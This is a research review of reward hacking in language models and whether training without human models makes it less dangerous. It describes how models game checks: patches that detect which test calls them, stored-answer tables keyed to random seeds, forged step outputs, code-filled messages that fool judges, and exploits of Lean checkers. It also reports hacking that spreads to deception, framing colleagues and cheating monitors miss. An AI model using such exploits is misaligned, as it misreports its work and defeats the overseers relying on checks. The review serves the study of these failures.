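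The less comforting reading is that preference training only hides hacking or delays it until the work gets difficult. Thaman favours something like this, arguing that such training suppresses hacking only while honest solutions remain manageable. The results for the siblings, R1-Zero and V3, are consistent with either view. R1-Zero hacked about 23 times as often as V3 on standard tasks but only about 6 times as often on the harder variants, which could mean that the training's effect on V3 weakens as tasks get harder. But the difference between their hacking rates grew from 13.3 to 18.4 percentage points. The first ratio is also very uncertain, because V3 produced only about two exploits on the standard tasks.

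An Anthropic experiment that Rogero summarises gives better evidence for concealment. Models that had learned to hack their rewards also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Human feedback training then removed this behaviour from casual conversation, but not from more complex tasks. We would expect this if the training had taught the models how to behave in the situations that raters saw. Preference data that included long technical tasks might have worked better. The pattern also need not hold for every model, since the Claude 4.5 models stayed below 2% even on Thaman's harder variants.

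To answer this question, researchers would need to train copies of one base model on the same checkers, give preference training to only some, and compare how often they hack on tasks well beyond those the raters saw. None of the comparisons above does this.

These tests also favour preference training, because nearly all of them count exploits of programs. They would miss a model that wins approval by flattering people or sounding more certain than it should. This risk is real, and DeepSeek limited its use of reward models because of it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when a model was trained on the reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. V3's 0.6% therefore doesn't show how often it misleads the people it was trained to please.

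## Can checkers be repaired without bringing human judgement back in?

Developers can only partly repair checkers without human judgement. They can close many loopholes with programs that contain no model of people, but somebody still has to define what counts as a right answer, and for most useful tasks that takes a person or a model trained on human text. Defenders of training without human models can blame reward hacking on bad checkers rather than on the design, but that defence works only if developers can build good checkers without putting a human model back into the reward.

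### How faulty real checkers are

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that each come with the correct fix and some tests. Rajan asked a language model to write patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the fault, showing it part of the correct fix as something to avoid. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the correct fix on additional inputs, and counted the patch as an exploit if the two behaved differently.

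With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted an exploit. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. One patch checked whether either of two test functions was calling it and behaved differently if so. Another patch set the security options only for the file names in the test.

The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. A model in training would not see the correct fix, and when Rajan hid it from Sonnet 5.5, the rate fell to 32.0%. A patch can also differ from the correct fix without being wrong. Only 21.8% of tasks had a Sonnet 5.5 exploit whose result differed from the correct fix's on an input mentioned in the fault report. An early version of the audit put Sonnet 4's rate at 28.6%, but on three of the 14 tasks it counted as exploited, the only "exploits" that passed were identical to the correct fix.

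Rajan also examined the test-passing attempts that had been used to fine-tune an open coding agent. Rajan ran 873 of these whose patches were not identical to the correct fix, and 19.4% behaved differently from that fix on a case described in the fault report. A model used to review those cases classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes and most of the other differences as harmless, such as a change in the order of results. With a second model's review, the estimate for wrong fixes ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%. One wrong patch detected the random seeds in the tests and returned answers from a stored table.

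A program could establish the 19.4% figure by running code. Reducing it to 6.9% required judging which differences mattered to the person who reported the fault. Rajan left that judgement to language models, and no person checked the labels.

### More tests

Language models can cheaply write more tests to repair a checker, but many of those tests may be wrong. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct patch. Some imported the wrong file, and at least one required the opposite of the documented behavior. Training on tests like these would penalize correct answers.

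A program can filter out tests that reject the correct fix by running them on that fix, but a test that passes this filter may still miss the exploit. In a run without the filter, a model judge marked 7 of 8 tasks as repaired by new tests, but Rajan ran the tests and could confirm only one repair.

Results improved once a program kept a test only if the correct fix passed it and the wrong patch failed it. Rajan's later pipeline produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the coding agent's training data. The method needs a correct fix, which usually comes from a person, and a wrong patch that somebody has already found, so it can't block exploits that nobody has thought of. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan's attacker still found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

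Developers can at least focus repairs on the worst test suites. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's comparison of weak and strong tests on MBPP, repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives.

### Fuzzing and invariance tests

Before any training, Ray fuzzed checkers, meaning he fed them many odd inputs to see where they broke. His system takes a task with a known answer and generates altered responses, such as one that gives two contradictory answers or a program that prints the expected output without computing it. It runs each response through the checker and a stricter version of it. If only the original checker accepts a response, that may be a false positive.

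Ray's deliberately faulty checkers accepted between 56% and 87% of the wrong responses, and the strict versions accepted none. For mathematics, a checker that took the first number it found accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, and comparing numbers more strictly cut it to zero.

Ray's result for a real checker is more ambiguous. Math-Verify, a widely used answer matcher, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the right number in prose without marking it as the final answer. Whether accepting them was an error depends on what the developer asked for. A stricter matcher accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of all responses, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. A checker for structured commands also accepted none of its 80 wrong responses, but only because it couldn't read any of them.

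Rajan applied a similar idea to scientific tasks by spoiling correct results in known ways, such as by adding noise or shuffling rows. No language model was involved. Of 40 graders, five accepted results they should have rejected. One checked only the number of rows in each table and the smallest value, so it gave full marks even when the required locations were missing. Rajan fixed four of the five. The last accepted a map whose values were 34% too high, and repairing it would require an expert to decide how much error a legitimate method may produce.

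Invariance tests change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and check whether the verdict changes. The isomorphic check that caught models listing trains one by one works this way, because a genuine rule still holds when the trains are renamed. The same approach can expose faults in a learned checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained on scores that another model gave its reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the trained model's answers without changing the logic, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

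These tests need no model of people, but someone has to know which changes don't affect the right answer. They also miss any shortcut that still works after the change. For instance, renaming the features in a security policy would not stop a model from padding its explanation with all of them.

### Hidden tests and locked files

Hiding the tests keeps a model from hard-coding the answers, and blocking access to files keeps it from editing them. Such barriers accounted for much of the drop in exploits when Thaman hardened the Reward Hacking Benchmark. Rajan's results also support hiding the tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, the attacker found exploits in only 2 of 62 tasks, and in both cases it had read the grading code.

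Finding every route to the protected information is difficult. Luo and colleagues repaired benchmarks in which agents had found the published solution, but blocking the route an agent had used sometimes left another route open. Replaying the old exploit made these repairs look successful, so they ran new agents on each repaired task and examined every pass again. No agent reached the protected information after the final repairs, although they tried this in only three case studies.

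Deciding which files to lock takes knowledge of people, even though locking them does not. Programmers often read a project's version history, and doing so counts as cheating here only because the benchmark's designers wanted to measure something else. Luo and colleagues used language models to classify which passes were legitimate. To check the models' labels, two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts. They agreed with each other on 31, and the models' labels matched theirs on all 31. The eight disagreements suggest that whether an attempt is cheating or resourceful is partly a matter of opinion.

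This cycle is also a form of outer-loop optimisation, which Kumar and Garrabrant saw as a slow threat to independent audits. Developers repair the exploits they notice, so after many rounds the remaining exploits are the ones they tend to miss.

### Language models as judges

Many tasks have no reference answer for a program to check against. A developer can instead use a language model to judge whether the work is good enough. This extends checking to emails, medical advice and essays, but it also puts a human model back into the reward.

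In *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), agents work on a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. A program checks details such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model judge decides whether the agent's wording means the same as a reference message. When the researchers trained an agent with these checks as the reward, it learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex fragments of code. The messages contained no useful information, but they overwhelmed the judge, which accepted them. The researchers fixed this by having the judge also check the style of each message.

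The improved checker agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, while a language model judging on its own agreed on 72%, so exact checks clearly help. But the attempts came from running various models on the benchmark, apparently not from agents trained to satisfy this checker, so the 98% may not hold under training.

Other judges have failed in even simpler ways. Gupta and Joshi report that meaningless responses, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, fooled Llama-3-70B 81% of the time on average. In one training run, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Another group trained its judge to reject the tricks the group had found, which cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42. A new search then found tricks that fooled judges trained this way 9% to 31% of the time.

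A person would immediately reject a message full of code fragments, so a human audit would catch these exploits. More capable judges may create a subtler problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that trained models against judges that reason before deciding, and kept a separate judge to measure real quality. The trained models learned to fool the separate judge as well. As judges become harder to fool with nonsense, their remaining errors may be more like human errors, and training would then teach a model something closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant feared.

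A better judge also can't make up for bad criteria. In a study of medical answers, researchers gave a strong judge a list of criteria and trained a model on its scores. For 78% of the prompts, other judges who did not see the criteria preferred the answers the model gave before this training.

### Proof checkers

Formal proof looks like the best answer to these problems, because a proof checker verifies every step instead of sampling a few inputs or estimating quality. In practice, though, failures have occurred both in the small kernel that checks Lean proofs and in the software around it.

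*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a failure outside the kernel. Lean's `apply?` command searches for a useful next step. A bug in older versions let it report success without the kernel having checked a complete proof. At least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on this bug.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report on a theorem-proving model from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a larger failure during training. The checker confirmed that the Lean code was valid and that the model had not altered the theorem, but it let the model change the definitions and commands around the theorem. Around step 80, the pass rate rose sharply. The developers wrote a program to look for cheating in the structure of each proof, then resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward.

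| Checks applied to 1,024 proofs | Model that learned to hack (step 100) | Model trained on the repaired reward (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid Lean code | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Also proves the original theorem | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Also passes the new structural check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The repair needed no human model and nearly doubled the share of valid proofs. It did not remove the habit at once, since 203 of the 702 proofs that passed the old checks still failed the new one. The developers caught the problem because the jump was so abrupt, and they might have missed a slower rise.

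The kernel has had bugs too. The most serious let someone prove "False", a contradiction from which any statement follows. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* describes one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* fixed another, found by Ramana Kumar, probably the same Kumar who co-wrote the 2019 post on human models.

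Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post in which skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of the proof. An unrelated bug also let the proof pass a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written kernel. The Lean developers issued a fix within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the problem.

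OpenAI's internal models then found three more ways to prove False, according to *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*. Nanoda also accepted one of the bogus proofs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that Trail of Bits researchers, also working with an OpenAI model, got Lean to approve a nonsensical proof of that theorem. They used a flaw in how Lean handles text, outside the kernel.

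These kernel bugs required carefully constructed input, and people and models found them while looking for weaknesses. In the known cases from training, models instead exploited the software around the kernel. The kernel is therefore still much closer to an exact checker than a test suite is. But training rewards any proof that passes, and capable models found faults in a kernel in the summer of 2026.

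People have built tools to guard against dishonest proofs. On the Lean forum, Rute (2025) proposed that one party write the theorem in a trusted file, an untrusted agent supply the proof, and a program confirm that the two statements match. A tool called comparator now does this, and it also permits only a conservative list of axioms and bans shortcuts that rely on the much larger compiler. Comparator alone did not protect against Kumar's bug, so the Lean developers recommend adding an up-to-date independent kernel. All of these defences are programs, and none requires any information about people.

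### The statement people meant

A perfect kernel would still leave the second gap, between the formal statement and the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give many examples. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a problem about differences can change meaning without any error message. One translation of a theorem about vector spaces left out the necessary condition that the space be finite-dimensional. Another problem required a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but its translation left out the second part.

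A mistranslation can also make a problem trivial. One statement assumed that no number smaller than *N* was a period of a certain sequence, but it didn't exclude zero, which always counts as a period under Lean's definition. The assumption could therefore never be true, so any conclusion could be proved from it.

Similarly, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of the mathematician Paul Erdős's Problem 124 that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The kernel checked the proof correctly, but if the goal was to solve Erdős's problem, the proof was still a false positive.

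Programs can find some of these faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings, many of them repeated across versions or harmless. In 398 cases the program proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample to the theorem. Such faults can lower scores as well as raise them. Two provers solved none of 20 faulty problems, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

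No program can tell whether a consistent, provable statement is the one somebody wanted. The researchers tested language models on this task, using 92 problems chosen because their labels were known. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only about a quarter of its warnings were right. The researchers recommend using models to decide where to look first, and call human review the "gold standard".

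Developers who need many formal problems can't rely much on human review. The LongCat team used a language model to judge whether each translation kept the original meaning. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates ordinary mathematical answers into Lean and then tries to prove them, and about 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Mathematics should be the easiest subject to translate this way, because its terms already have exact definitions.

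### What people still have to supply

| Repair | What somebody must supply | Does it put a human model into the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| More tests | A correct solution and known wrong ones | No, if a program confirms every test |
| Fuzzing | Rules for which answers are right | No |
| Invariance tests | Changes that leave the right answer alone | No |
| Hidden tests and locked files | A decision about what the model may use | No, unless a model judges each attempt |
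| Model judge | Criteria or a reference answer | Yes |
| Proof checker | A faithful formal statement | Not in checking the proof, but often in translating the problem |

The defender of the human-free design is therefore right about much of reward hacking. Where a task already has a precise goal, programs can remove many false positives, and a person who writes a reference solution or a theorem reveals little about how people think. Such checks satisfy the proposal much better than a language model's judgement would.

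But every repair in the table starts from a decision about what the task is for, and only a person or a human model can make that decision. Kumar and Garrabrant listed making useful tasks precise as a difficulty of their own proposal, and the evidence from Lean suggests it is hard even for textbook exercises. Writing the specification for their transport network would be most of the work, because it would have to include what passengers need and which compromises they would accept.

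People could do this work by hand, which would keep human models out of training, but it would be slow. AlphaProof's developers did it by hand only for the olympiad problems and used a language model for the training statements. A developer who ruled out language models could let the system invent its own problems, as Minimo does, but nothing in its training would steer it towards theorems that people want.

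## Is reward hacking less dangerous in a system that knows little about people?

Reward hacking is probably less dangerous in a system that knows little about people, provided that somebody inspects the system's work before relying on it. Learning to cheat a grading program does not teach a system to deceive a person, and most of the hazards in the original argument depend on knowledge of people. But a system trained without human text would lack things that help developers notice and correct hacking, including reasoning they can read.

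### The original hazards

Kumar and Garrabrant named six hazards of human models: audits that are less independent, wrongly encoded values, manipulation, threats, mind crime and unexpected agents. Hacking a checker relates mainly to the first two.

Passing an audit can become weaker evidence that a design is good, even if the audit stays independent. In the city-planning example, 83% of the designs that passed inspection were good when the system knew nothing about planners. Suppose the system trained on a program that scores simulated journeys, and learned to exploit errors in the simulation, so that only 5 of its 100 designs are good instead of 20. If the planners still miss one bad design in 20, an average of 4.75 bad designs pass along with the 5 good ones, and the share of passing designs that are good drops to 51%. If the system also knows what planners overlook, so that half of its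 bad designs look good to them, that share drops to about 10%. The numbers are invented, but they show why hacking is much worse when the system also knows about people.

The 51% figure is based on the assumption that planners are no more likely to miss a hacked design than any other bad one, which may be too optimistic. Whoever wrote the simulation may have forgotten the same things the planners forget, such as the night timetable. Training would then favour designs with faults that planners miss, even though the system has no model of people. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing auditors who had no part in writing the checker. Many hacks are also crude, and a reader would notice an empty model file or a table of stored answers. But a reader might miss the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment, because they look like honest attempts.

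Reward hacking shows that the objective encoded in a checker can differ from the one its developers intended. Kumar and Garrabrant expected such mistakes in encoding values, so they preferred abstract objectives like solving puzzles. Passing tests is similarly abstract, so a system that pursues it too hard should fail in less terrible ways than one with a garbled version of human values. But the harm still depends on how people use the results. Faulty medical device software that passes its tests could hurt patients no matter how little the system knew about them.

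Hacking a checker gives a system practice at finding faults in software, a skill it might apply to other software, but no practice at manipulating people.

Reward hacking barely affects the other three hazards. A system that optimizes only for test results gives an outsider no reason to threaten people. Deleting a function to pass a test does not involve simulating anyone who could suffer. Cheating a test also does not involve predicting people who make plans, which was the worry about unexpected agents. Because the checker scores only results, the system can reach them by any internal method, including an agent-like one, but this is equally true when it solves problems honestly.

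### Knowledge needed for an exploit

Known exploits differ a lot in how much a system must know about people to plan them.

| Exploit | Knowledge of people needed |
|---|---|
| Listing the examples instead of finding a rule | None |
| Deleting the function that causes a failure | None |
| Guessing which cases a test's author forgot | Some, about how people write tests |
| Guessing which folder contains the answers | Some, about how programmers name and store files |
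| Flattering a user or citing a fake authority | Much, about what people like and trust |
| Hiding a weak argument behind polished writing | Much, about what reviewers skim |

In Thaman's benchmark, one model reasoned that a directory next to the logs "likely contains indexing metadata or precomputed summaries". Someone who had never seen how programmers organise their work could not make that guess, but they could still open every folder and look. Using leaked information like this accounted for 24% of the exploits in the benchmark. The most common kind, at 31%, was skipping a required step and forging its output, which mostly requires knowing what the checker reads.

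*HARVE* (2026), a paper on making reward models harder to fool, provides the examples that require the most knowledge of people. Its benchmark contains 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one hacked, and the hacks include unsupported authority, excessive agreement with the user and polished style that hides factual errors. A reward model imitates human judgement, so an answer that fools it in these ways has a fair chance of fooling people too.

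Trial and error can replace knowledge of people, as it did for Ofria's digital organisms. A system that knew nothing about people could stumble on flattery if reviewers scored millions of its answers. Knowledge therefore matters most when a system gets few attempts. In training, a system gets millions of attempts against a checker. In an independent audit it gets very few and doesn't learn from them, so it could become very good at hacking tests and still be bad at fooling an auditor.

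### From hacking to other misconduct

In language models, bad behaviour in one narrow area can spread to others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code (described in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

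*School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 paper by Taylor and colleagues, studied behaviour closer to reward hacking than insecure code is. Its training examples were low-stakes tasks whose prompts revealed a flaw in the grading, such as a thank-you note scored by counting phrases like "grateful". According to Thaman, a model trained on such examples learned to hack in new settings and sometimes showed unrelated harmful behaviour. Several later papers cite a report by Anthropic that found a similar spread after reinforcement learning in its production coding environments.

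In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) produced the spread with reinforcement learning in an open experiment. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time. They also scored worse on average across ten measures of misconduct, including one that tested whether a model would frame a colleague to gain influence. Models that never learned to hack showed no such change.

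Cheating on coding tests can make a model behave worse in situations unrelated to code. The best explanation is that the model learned from human text what kind of character cheats. A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this. They kept the insecure code in the training data but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The model trained on this data did not misbehave more broadly, presumably because writing insecure code for a class doesn't require malice.

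Permission to hack had a similar effect. When Jose and Stastny told models in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable, the models hacked just as much but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never hacked. This technique is called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that even calling the model "a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompt reduced later misconduct in three settings. The prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour, so training changes the model's general character less.

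In another experiment, Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 19,000 invented documents that described reward hackers as judging right and wrong by consequences. After the model learned to hack, it judged by consequences more often when answering ethical questions. Learning to hack had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents. This is their most direct evidence that what a model has learned about reward hackers affects how hacking changes its other behavior.

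Jose and Stastny could not use the same method to stop the spread. After training on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as helpful to developers, a model spoke well of hacking, even when challenged. But once it learned to hack, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not seen the documents. They suggest that pretraining "presumably" creates a link between hacking and bad character that is too strong for a small amount of later text to undo. They did not vary pretraining, so this explanation is an inference.

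*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) had more success with a similar approach, reducing misconduct outside the area of training from 0.41 to 0.17. But the harmful training in that study used risky advice rather than reward hacking, so the result does not show whether early training can stop reward hacking from leading to wider misconduct.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds some support for the role of pretraining. The researchers recorded a pretrained model's internal activity as it processed a set of test questions, and could predict from that activity how badly the model would answer each question after narrow fine-tuning.

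Permission doesn't fully solve the problem, though. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with insecure code for teaching, and GPT-4.1 behaved well on ordinary questions. But when a question resembled the training prompts, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Jose and Stastny also mention that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran a replication and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models they tested. So there is good evidence that meaning matters but weaker evidence that developers can control it.

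A narrow change in behavior can also spread in a model trained without human text. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, pretrained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences of symbols. Each task had two acceptable answers, such as the last or first step in a sequence. They trained the model to prefer one answer everywhere, then trained it to give the other in a single kind of task and setting. The switch spread to other settings and, to a lesser degree, to other tasks. It spread further from tasks the model had learned well.

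Askin and colleagues label the second answer "misaligned", though neither answer is wrong or harmful. Their result suggests that spreading is an ordinary effect of how networks generalise. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) defends this view against explanations that treat models like people. Human text seems to determine what the behaviour spreads to. A system that had never read about cheats and villains might carry a hack from one checker to the next, but it would not have learned to link hacking with blackmail.

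Even a language model may not learn to see itself as a cheat from false positives that reward honest mistakes. Zhang points out that ordinary wrong programs lack the "cheating semantics" behind the spread from reward hacking to other misconduct, though his experiment did not test this.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, proposes a different route to misconduct. It argues that training on shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, and to study the evaluator instead. If that is right, it matters who or what the model takes its evaluator to be. A system that knows only about programs could apply the lesson to other programs. A language model also knows that people review its work, so it could apply the lesson to them. The audit would then lose some of its independence, even though the checker contained no human model.

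### Norms and instructions

Human text also contains a lot about how to behave well. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one part of it by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on different text. They then gave each model scenarios in which an AI chooses between a good action and a tempting bad one.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices | Bad choices in scenarios unlike the added documents |
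|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text made the model behave better, as Kumar and Garrabrant might have hoped, but adding good examples helped much more. The filter removed text about AI, not text about people in general, so this is only a partial test of their idea. The scenarios were also multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may be better than its actions. Still, the results fit Byrnes's argument that a developer who leaves out human text also leaves out good examples.

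A model that has learned norms from text can still learn to break them if it is rewarded for doing so. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a set of rules that included being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then trained it in coding environments that rewarded cheating. This training raised the original model's cheating rate on a set of impossible coding problems from 3% to 38%, and the models that had learned the rules also learned to cheat. They still cheated less than the original on the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks, which were unlike the coding problems, so the rules still had some influence where cheating had not been rewarded.

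Knowing the rules also let the models argue that the rules did not apply. In a parallel experiment that rewarded harmful answers, 92% of the rule-trained models' harmful answers followed reasoning of this kind, for instance that a home-made blade was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. On some coding tasks, monitors also caught a smaller share of the rule-trained models' cheating. A system that had never learned any norms would not make such excuses, and its hacks might be easier to recognise. That is an advantage of Kumar and Garrabrant's design, but the system would also have no norms to restrain it in cases the checker did not cover.

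Developers would also be unable to give the system ordinary instructions. Prompts that permitted hacking changed what Jose and Stastny's models learned from it only because the models could understand the permission. A system trained without human text might not need that remedy if it doesn't associate hacking with other bad behavior, but developers could not use words to correct any other problems that arose.

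### Readable reasoning

In 2021 Garrabrant acknowledged that a system that learned to reason by trial and error might do so in ways nobody could follow. Language models start with human language and usually write out their reasoning, which gives developers something to check. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards often makes this reasoning more informative at first.

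Xiong and colleagues trained two small models and added hints to their test questions. A separate monitoring model classified, from the reasoning, whether a hint had influenced each answer. The main score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. If it flags 80% and clears 75%, the score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

Over the first 300 training steps, this score rose by as much as 0.11 with mathematics problems and 0.17 with instruction-following tasks. Over the next 500 steps, it fell 0.04 below its peak with mathematics and rose another 0.03 with instruction following. A mixture of all the tasks produced the largest gain in this later period, 0.09. The reward covered only accuracy and format, so the models became easier to monitor without any human feedback. But the tasks that helped most involved doing what a person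 asks, and a developer trying to avoid human models would have few of those.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, are more pessimistic. They define language drift as the average divergence between what people would write in response to a prompt *x* and what the model π writes:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

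They prove that training on fixed examples puts an upper limit on drift, while rewarding correct answers does not. The reward depends only on the answer, so the reasoning before it can change in any way that leaves the answer correct. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They conclude that developers may be unable to keep the most advanced models readable without making them worse.

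The second proof is weaker than that conclusion. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time and wrongly 40% of the time, always in plain English. A model that answers in the same plain English but is right 99.9% of the time has a drift of

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.999} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.001} \approx 2.1$$

If a model becomes right 99.9999% of the time, its drift rises to about 4.9, even though its writing is no harder to read. Under this definition, being more reliable than people counts as drift. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on problems people cannot solve, a model must either reason in new ways or use familiar words with new meanings. That is plausible, but new reasoning can still be readable, as new mathematics usually is.

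Sullivan and Koller's experiments are better evidence. When a task was new to the models, so that training could not simply bring out an existing ability, they drifted more under verifiable rewards than under supervised training. Separate runs with the same starting model and data produced different habits of language. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose in which leading models sometimes wrote passages that made no sense to people. Removing those passages made the models' answers considerably worse, so the passages apparently helped the models.

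A system that had never seen human language would have no readable style to drift away from. Sullivan and Koller mention a 2018 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel in which simple networks, trained from scratch to reach goals together, invented their own code out of abstract symbols. Formal languages partly solve this problem. People can follow each line of the proofs that Minimo and AlphaGeometry produce, because the designers chose the language. But a proof shows only that its conclusion follows, not what else the system considered or why it tried that proof.

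Developers would have to inspect the network itself, as Garrabrant originally planned. This would not require the system to think in English, but it depends on inspection methods that developers do not use in ordinary training on verifiable rewards. With today's language models, readable reasoning makes supervision easier.

### Three views of the proposal

Models have learned to cheat checkers, even though checkers take people out of the feedback, and so have programs such as GenProg that had no language model. This does not refute Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal, because they never claimed that their design would prevent cheating. A stronger objection is that their case rests on audits, and Ofria's organisms got past his tests without modelling him. The best reply is that his tests were part of the selection, not an independent audit.

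Reward hacking is relevant to the proposal even though nobody has tried it. The reward for a false positive is the same wherever a system's knowledge comes from, and evolved programs and game-playing agents found false positives without any text. A defender could reply that the language models that hack all learned from human text, and that their developers did not confirm that they avoided thinking about people. But the lack of a direct test leaves the proposal's safety benefits unproven too. The reply is stronger against the experiments on blackmail and framing colleagues, because that misconduct seems to depend on what models have read.

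Hubinger came closest to a middle view in 2020, when he called STEM AI "likely not outer aligned" but expected it to be much less able to trick people. Applied to training on checkers, his view implies that keeping a system from learning about people removes the dangers that depend on that knowledge, but not those that come from a wrong objective. This assumes that deceiving a reviewer takes knowledge that hacking a test does not, and that training on a checker does not supply that knowledge. The evidence supports both assumptions for systems of moderate ability, so this view fits the evidence best.

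The strongest objection is that the system may not stay ignorant of people. Shah feared that a far more capable system would quickly learn about them, and a system that has learned to value its score over the task would have a reason to. It would also have no good examples to fall back on, and perhaps no reasoning that people could read. Garrabrant's plan to use the design only for a limited time depends on developers recognising when a system is becoming that capable, which is harder to measure if the system hacks its tests.
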